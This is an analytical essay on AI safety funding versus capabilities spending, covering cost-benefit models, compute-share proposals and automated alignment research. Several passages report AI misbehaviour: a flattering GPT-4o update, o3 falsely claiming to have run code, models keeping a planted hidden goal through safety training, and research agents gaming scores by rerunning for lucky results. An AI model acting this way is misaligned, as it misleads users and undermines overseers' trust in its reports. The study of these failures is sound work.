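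AI companies also give money to outsiders, but the amounts they disclose are small relative to their spending. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropists in late 2023. OpenAI spent about $10 million every ten hours on computing for research and development in 2025. In October 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, promised British researchers computing for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Nvidia valued it at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, but providing it may cost the company a good deal less.

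Companies' spending on their own safety research is much harder to estimate because they don't publish it. *Safety Spending at Scale* guesses $400 million to $700 million for 2025, more than half of its worldwide total of $700 million to $1.25 billion. It cites team sizes and public reports in general terms but shows no calculation. Its guess for philanthropy, $150 million to $250 million, is well below what Coefficient Giving alone committed that year, which is a reason to be cautious about its other figures.

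A low estimate of the companies' safety spending is about $50 million a year, based on McAleese's figure of 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, at $500,000 each, with negligible spending on computing. A high estimate is about $1 billion, based on Glass.ai's figure of 373 people, at $1 million each, plus a share of research computing equal to their 3.4% share of staff. That computing comes to about $610 million if Google DeepMind and Anthropic together spent as much on research computing in 2025 as OpenAI, which spent $9 billion.

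The high estimate is 20 times the low one. The two versions of Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure differ by only 17%.

### What capabilities research costs

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing from reports in The Information and The New York Times. The reported amounts were $3 billion for training models, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was only the part of the research cost that OpenAI had charged to that year. Epoch assumed that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years, so it doubled the figure to $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch combined them into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

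The numbers come originally from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter of the year were projections. Epoch thinks they are roughly right but not completely reliable. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion and reportedly lost a lot of money, which is consistent with spending $6 billion or more on computing.

Epoch AI estimated that about $500 million of the $5 billion, or 10% of R&D computing, was spent on the final training runs for all of the models OpenAI released over about a year. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work, so counting only final training runs would miss about nine tenths of the computing used for capabilities research. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million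 and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion, with a geometric mean of about $390 million.

OpenAI's spending on R&D computing was set to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)*. Its total computing budget is larger because it also covers serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts that total at about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple the year before, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. R&D would then be a little over half of the 2025 total.

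Anthropic's stock market filing gives a single figure for the computing and infrastructure used both to develop new models and to answer customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that this spending reached $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Sales were growing fast and brought in $16.3 billion over the same six months, so counting all of the spending as research would seriously overstate Anthropic's research budget.

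The largest totals are for capital spending, meaning money for buildings, chips and other equipment. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to spend 77% more than their $410 billion of 2025. Most of this is not research, for several reasons:

- A data centre lasts for years, so its full price isn't the cost of one year's work.
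- Much of the equipment serves customers. Google rents computing to other firms, and both Google and Meta use a lot of it to choose what people see online.
- The five AI developers with the most computing probably had less than half of the world's supply between them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.
- AI companies rent many of these machines. In 2024, OpenAI did its work in data centres that Microsoft owned, so adding Microsoft's capital spending to OpenAI's computing bill counts the same chips twice.

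Suppose the equipment lasts five years, half of it serves the leading AI developers, and they use half of their share for R&D, as OpenAI did in 2025. Then $725 billion of capital spending provides roughly $36 billion of R&D computing a year, a twentieth of that spending. The five-year life is a guess, and the leading developers' share is near the highest consistent with Epoch's estimate.

### One safety figure, many ratios

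Dividing each of these totals by the same $500 million of philanthropic money shows how far apart the ratios can be.

| What counts as capabilities spending | Amount | Ratio to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs for OpenAI's released models, 2024 | $0.5 billion | 1 to 1 |
| OpenAI's R&D computing, 2025 | $9 billion | 18 to 1 |
| All of OpenAI's computing, 2025 | about $17 billion | 33 to 1 |
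| "Capabilities investment" in *Safety Spending at Scale* | over $100 billion | over 200 to 1 |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2025 | $410 billion | 820 to 1 |
| Four companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | $725 billion | 1,450 to 1 |

*Safety Spending at Scale* gives a ratio between roughly 100 to 1 and 150 to 1 because it divides its $100 billion figure by a safety total that includes its guess for the companies. Its own numbers give a ratio between 80 to 1 and 143 to 1. The guess makes up more than half of the safety total, so the ratio is no more reliable than the guess.

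If capabilities spending is $725 billion, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 implies safety spending of about $73 million. That is close to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants for 2026 and to the $50 million estimated for all safety spending in 2020, which would give a ratio of 14,500 to 1. A ratio that high therefore depends on using a safety figure that is several years old or covers only a small part of the field, and a capabilities figure that is mostly spending on buildings and chips.

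Adding up several years on one side only can also produce a large ratio. The New York Times counted up to $807 billion in agreements by Anthropic for computing, chips and data centres over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Dividing that by one year of safety grants gives a ratio of 1,600 to 1. Manifund's database of AI safety funding since 2007 totals $3.5 billion, which is still less than half of OpenAI's expected spending on R&D computing for 2025.

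### Is safety money catching up?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff at the leading AI companies. It concluded that investments in capabilities "continue to outpace safety efforts", but didn't give a ratio. "Outpace" could mean that capabilities spending is larger, which is certainly true, or that it is growing faster.

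Whether safety funding is growing faster than capabilities spending is less clear. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, philanthropic safety commitments will be 2.6 to 3.7 times their 2025 level. Over the same year, OpenAI's computing budget roughly tripled and the four companies' capital spending rose by a factor of 1.8. The ratio of capital spending to philanthropic safety money would therefore fall from about 820 to 1 in 2025 to between 390 and 560 to 1 in 2026. The gap in dollars would still widen, because safety funding would grow by about $1 billion and OpenAI's computing budget alone by more than $30 billion.

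One year of unusually high grants is not enough to establish a trend. Most of the increase comes from Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, so some of the growth from other funders also comes from him.

### The like-for-like comparison

The fairest comparison is between the cost of safety research and the cost of other research, counting salaries and research computing but not customer service or buildings. Under the assumptions above, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together spent about $18 billion on R&D computing in 2025. Adding 5,200 technical staff at $500,000 to $1 million each brings the total to between $21 billion and $23 billion.

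The companies spend somewhere between $50 million and $1 billion on their own safety research, so their ratio of capabilities to safety spending is anywhere from about 440 to 1 to about 22 to 1. Adding philanthropic and government money to the safety side narrows the range to between roughly 40 to 1 and 15 to 1, because the outside money is better known. This second range is less like for like, since it includes grants for policy and training and leaves out what other developers and universities spend on capabilities. Even so, a ratio in the tens is much easier to defend than one in the thousands.

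Better staff lists would be of limited help in estimating safety spending, because computing costs much more than people do. OpenAI's $9 billion was about $3 million for each of its 3,000 employees, several times what most of them earn. At $1 million a person in pay, a safety team of 50 would cost about $200 million a year with an average share of the computing, but about $50 million with almost none. An average share may be too high an estimate, since OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently never came close to getting the computing the company had promised it.

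*Safety Spending at Scale* also claims that Anthropic devotes 5 to 8% to safety, without saying what the percentage applies to or where it comes from. If it applies to the company's computing and infrastructure costs, the amount for the first half of 2026 would be $450 million to $720 million, which is about the page's guess for all the leading companies in the whole of 2025. If it applies only to research salaries, the amount could be a small fraction of that.

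Even a company that wanted to publish an honest figure for safety spending would have to decide what to count. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a bioweapon uses the same chips, and often the same training run, as training it to write better code. Filtering every message that customers send also makes the product safer, and may cost more than the research that produced the filter. An accountant could reasonably classify either cost as safety or product development, and the cost of running the filter isn't research spending.

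## Is safety research too small?

The answer depends heavily on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, built an economic model in which a 1% chance of human extinction over ten years would justify spending more than 15% of GDP on reducing it. With the other settings unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero if the chance is below about 0.24%. Estimates from informed people are both above and below that threshold. People who consider the risk serious also disagree about whether more researchers would reduce it.

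### Comparisons with other fields

80,000 Hours argues that the field is too small by comparing it with environmental work. The Nature Conservancy, one American conservation charity, has around 3,000 to 4,000 employees. That is about three times McAleese's total of 1,100 people in AI safety, and close to 80,000 Hours' estimate of "a few thousand". One reader of McAleese's count compared it with 690,900 green jobs in Britain and 16.2 million renewable energy jobs worldwide, both in 2023.

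The number of climate scientists would be a fairer comparison than the jobs figures. Many of the 16.2 million people must be building, installing or running equipment, while most of the people McAleese counted do research, policy work or campaigning. Someone who fits solar panels is applying an existing solution, so the nearest equivalent in AI might be an engineer who maintains a chatbot's safety filters. McAleese's list leaves out most of those engineers.

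Even a fair comparison couldn't show how large the field ought to be, because that depends on the size of the risk and how much of it research could remove. In his reply to the reader, McAleese gave the extreme examples of the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, which took one person, Newton.

### Calls for a larger share

In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, according to 80,000 Hours. But that doesn't show whether they wanted safety to be 5% of AI research or 50%. They were also judging the field as it was in 2023, when safety made up 1.5% of the papers at three leading conferences. That share had reached 8.3% by 2026, so some of the 70% may now have what they wanted.

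In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. They argued that developers can't solve problems such as dishonest output by training bigger models with more computing power, and that these problems probably won't resolve themselves as capabilities improve.

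OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spent roughly $21 billion to $24 billion on research in 2025. If they had spent a third of that on safety, the total would have been $7 billion to $8 billion, between 7 and 150 times what they actually spent on safety, depending on which estimate of their safety spending is right. A third of their technical staff would be about 1,760 people, nearly three times the number of technical safety researchers McAleese found worldwide.

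Bengio and his co-authors argued for a third because the stakes are high, but they did not calculate that fraction. Their list of research topics is broad and includes reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks, so a company could get part of the way to a third by relabelling work it already does.

The more recent *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing, rather than their money, to safety research.

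| Proposal | Share for safety | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | at least 33% | AI research budgets of technology companies and public funders |
| OpenAI's pledge of 2023 | 20%, over four years | computing it had secured by then |
| AI Futures Project | about 5%, later about 25% | all of a company's computing |
| Jones | at least 1% | GDP, for anything that reduces the risk |

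The AI Futures Project's demand for 25% of computing to go to safety is the most drastic of these for an AI company. Customers would get at least 70%, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities research. Safety would then get at least five times as much computing as capabilities research. By contrast, a company that met the demand for a third of its research budget would spend half as much on safety as on other research.

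### What a cost-benefit calculation gives

Jones is an economist at Stanford, and he started from the way American agencies value lives. They will spend about $10 million to prevent one death, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. His simplified formula for the best share of GDP to spend each year is:

share ≈ (removable risk × value of remaining life) − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × years)

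Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years and that spending could remove half of that risk. He values the life a typical person would have left by then at about 120 years of consumption, so the first term is 0.005 × 120 = 0.6. Effectiveness is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one full year of GDP would eliminate. He sets it at a half, so the second term is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10) = 0.2.

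The formula gives 40% of GDP, but it works only for small shares. The full model gives 15.8%, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% instead of 1%. When Jones varied his assumptions at random, the average was above 8%. Counting the value of future generations, which these estimates leave out, would raise the result.

Jones told his business school, Stanford GSB (2026), that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, around 200 times a generous estimate of current safety spending worldwide.

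That money wouldn't all go to research. Jones compares it with the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly through lost economic activity, to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Delaying a profitable but dangerous AI model would be a similar cost. Jones accepts that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. The weakest input to his model is the effectiveness of the spending, because there is no evidence on how much risk a trillion dollars of safety work would remove. The field is also short of experienced supervisors, so it couldn't absorb that much money quickly.

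### Would a few good people be enough?

McAleese thinks that "a few thousand talented and focused people" can make progress on a major technical problem. He compared AI safety with several past technical projects, using staff numbers from ChatGPT with web search. A reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. The comparison also suffers from selection bias, because people remember the projects that worked. If a few thousand is the right size, a field of 1,100 is still too small.

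Price's law is another reason to care less about the total number of people in the field. Under this law, the number of people who do half the work is the square root of the total, so 20 of the 400 people in AI safety in 2022 would have done half the work. The commenter who applied the law to AI safety thought this "quite possible" and expected the pattern to hold for quality as well as quantity. The square root of the 1,104 people in 2025 is 33, so nearly tripling the field would have added only 13 people to the group doing half the work.

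There is little evidence that AI safety follows this rule. In 2022 McAleese fitted a different curve, Lotka's law, to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum:

number of people with X posts = C ÷ X^2.3

C is the number of people with one post. McAleese set C at 80, which gives 16 people with two posts, 6 with three, and so on. Rounded to whole people, his curve gives 111 authors and 182 posts, with half of the posts written by the 26 most prolific authors, compared with the roughly 11 that Price's law predicts. On this curve, doubling the number of authors also doubles the number of posts, because the field gains prolific and occasional authors in the same proportion. A count of posts doesn't measure their quality, so a small group could still have produced most of the important ideas.

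The field might need to grow even if only a few researchers turn out to be exceptional, because nobody can reliably identify them before they have done any research. Recruiting 500 people to find 10 exceptional ones could be worthwhile, but it would be a poor use of the other 490 people's time if they could have done something better.

The topics researchers choose may matter more than the number of researchers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams found nine papers on safety evaluations from the three leading companies, three on making AI honest, two on designing systems to be safe from the start, and none on risks that arise when many AI systems interact. They advised funders to consider what research the companies will do anyway, to avoid funding the same work.

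More research also doesn't help if developers don't use the results. Casper and Mindermann want safety research to keep pace with capabilities, but they note that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, developers lacked a strong enough incentive to use the methods.

### If the risk is small

Some people think a small field is about right because they doubt that AI will try to take over. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which 80,000 Hours cites, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that future AI systems will be useful tools under human control, not agents that pursue goals of their own. If so, ordinary engineering might deal with most of the problems. Companies already have a commercial reason to do it, since few customers want a system that lies to them or ignores their instructions.

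80,000 Hours replies that AI companies want to automate whole jobs, and that a system with its own goals may be the easiest way to do it. Keeping a person in charge could also make the results worse, since there is evidence that AI already does better alone than with a human partner in chess and medical diagnosis. The profit motive has not prevented every fault either. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users absurdly, and its o3 model sometimes claimed to have run code on a laptop it could not use.

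Those two cases don't settle much, because people noticed both faults. Ordinary engineering relies on this, but it would fail with a system that behaved well until it was too late to correct. Anthropic's researchers have shown that this is possible in a simple form. They gave models a hidden malicious goal, and the models kept it through safety training while appearing harmless. But the researchers deliberately gave the models this goal, so the experiment doesn't show how often one would arise by accident.

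Jones's model gives an idea of how small the risk must be before spending nothing is best. The table shows the results of his full equation for several forecasts. Each forecast is spread evenly over the years it covers to get a risk per decade, and the other settings are unchanged.

| Forecast | Risk per decade | Best spending |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | nothing |
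| Superforecasters, 2023, after discussion: 1% by 2070 | 0.2% | nothing |
| AI experts, 2022: 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | about 5% of GDP |
| Jones's baseline | 1% | 15.8% of GDP |

The second forecast covers existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, and the 2022 forecasts cover human extinction. All of these forecasts come from 80,000 Hours, which adds that AI has since advanced faster than expected.

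Small changes in the assumptions can reverse these answers, so disagreement about the size of the field is mostly disagreement about the assumptions. If the risk is concentrated in the next ten years instead of spread evenly, all three forecasts would justify spending something. If spending a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the risk would have to exceed about 1.6% before any spending was worthwhile. Someone who values future generations about four times as much as the people alive today would want to spend something even under the lowest forecast.

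### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

Giving safety a larger share of AI research might not reduce the risk if the safety research also makes AI more powerful, as training on human feedback did. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks regulators would find it very hard to separate the two. It therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the results, and most of the code, from the computing they set aside for safety. A company that used this computing to improve its models would bear the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors.

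Publication could make the safety research less useful, because companies might keep their newest methods out of it to avoid revealing them. The project accepts this risk but would let outside auditors approve exceptions. It would start with a share of 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

In one projection, the AI Futures Project assumes that using 25% of computing power for safety advances capabilities as much as using another 5% directly for capabilities. In effect, a fifth of the safety work is then capabilities work. This assumption is a guess, but *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes a model that can be used to work out what would follow from it.

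Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines an AI company that puts 50% of its computing into capabilities, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. In his main scenario, the speed of progress rises with the square root of the computing used for capabilities. If a fifth of safety work also counts, capabilities effectively get 51%. Now raise safety's share to 25%:

- If the extra 20 points come from capabilities, capabilities effectively get 35%, and progress slows by 17%.
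- If they come from customers, capabilities effectively get 55%, and progress speeds up by 4%.

Giving safety research the same share of computing power can therefore slow AI down or speed it up, depending on what the company cuts. A 4% speedup might still be worth it, since safety research would have five times as much computing power.

Gan's calculations suggest large benefits from moving computing from customers to safety work when that work doesn't also advance capabilities. In his main scenario, which covers 18 months of very rapid progress, this shift cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with a lower estimate. He warns that these results depend on judgments about the risk and aren't forecasts. He also finds that fixing safety's share in advance, before anyone knows how well safety research works, has little downside unless that research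 also advances capabilities.

The overlap varies by subject. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen probably does little to improve its programming. Someone worried about spillover could fund more work of that kind without wanting a smaller field.

### When AI systems do the research

Measures based on people also leave out research by AI systems. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether AI models could help alignment researchers as much as they already help to develop new models. A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

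Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. A monitoring model then checked the code. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. The agents shared their scores and tried again. The researchers didn't allow the agents to copy answers from a stronger model, and they rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

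For each test, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so they couldn't succeed by improving results on one test and ignoring the others.

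The agents found methods that worked on all ten problems. The leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the ones chosen for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents' methods closed an average of 85% of the gap and the human ideas 20%, but Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

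The contest was also unequal, because the people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents made roughly 150 attempts per problem. The best of 150 noisy scores will be partly due to luck, as Chen and his co-authors acknowledge. They take the study as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which sells the model they tested.

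Another result is harder to explain by the number of attempts. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so the agents didn't seem to need an experienced person to choose a direction for them. Excluding the chips for training, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

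The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same model to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded these methods, but the monitor might have missed better-hidden cheating.

In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8. This closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, so the result doesn't show that it could replace the rest of that training.

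Progress on all ten problems could be measured, which isn't true of much alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, 2026) argues that even honest AI agents doing research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a new model was safe when it wasn't. Chen and his co-authors acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check.

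It isn't obvious how to include agents in a headcount. At eight hours each, the 1,601 methods would take one person more than six years of full-time work, but counting the agents as six researchers would exaggerate what they did, because many of the methods were variations on the same idea. On flattery, 98% of the methods used one published technique.

How AI agents affect the neglectedness of safety research depends on whether they still need human researchers. If agents make each of N researchers five times as productive, a newcomer still adds 1/N to the field's work. But if agents do the work of A researchers on their own, a newcomer adds only 1/(N + A). With 1,104 people and agents doing the work of another 1,104, a newcomer's proportional contribution is half what it would be without agents.

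Agents work on capabilities too, and Chen and his co-authors worry that alignment will improve more slowly because it is easier to tell whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become better aligned. Safety's share of computing would be a better guide than its share of researchers, because a company could keep 5% of its researchers on safety and still give 99% of its research computing to agents working on capabilities.
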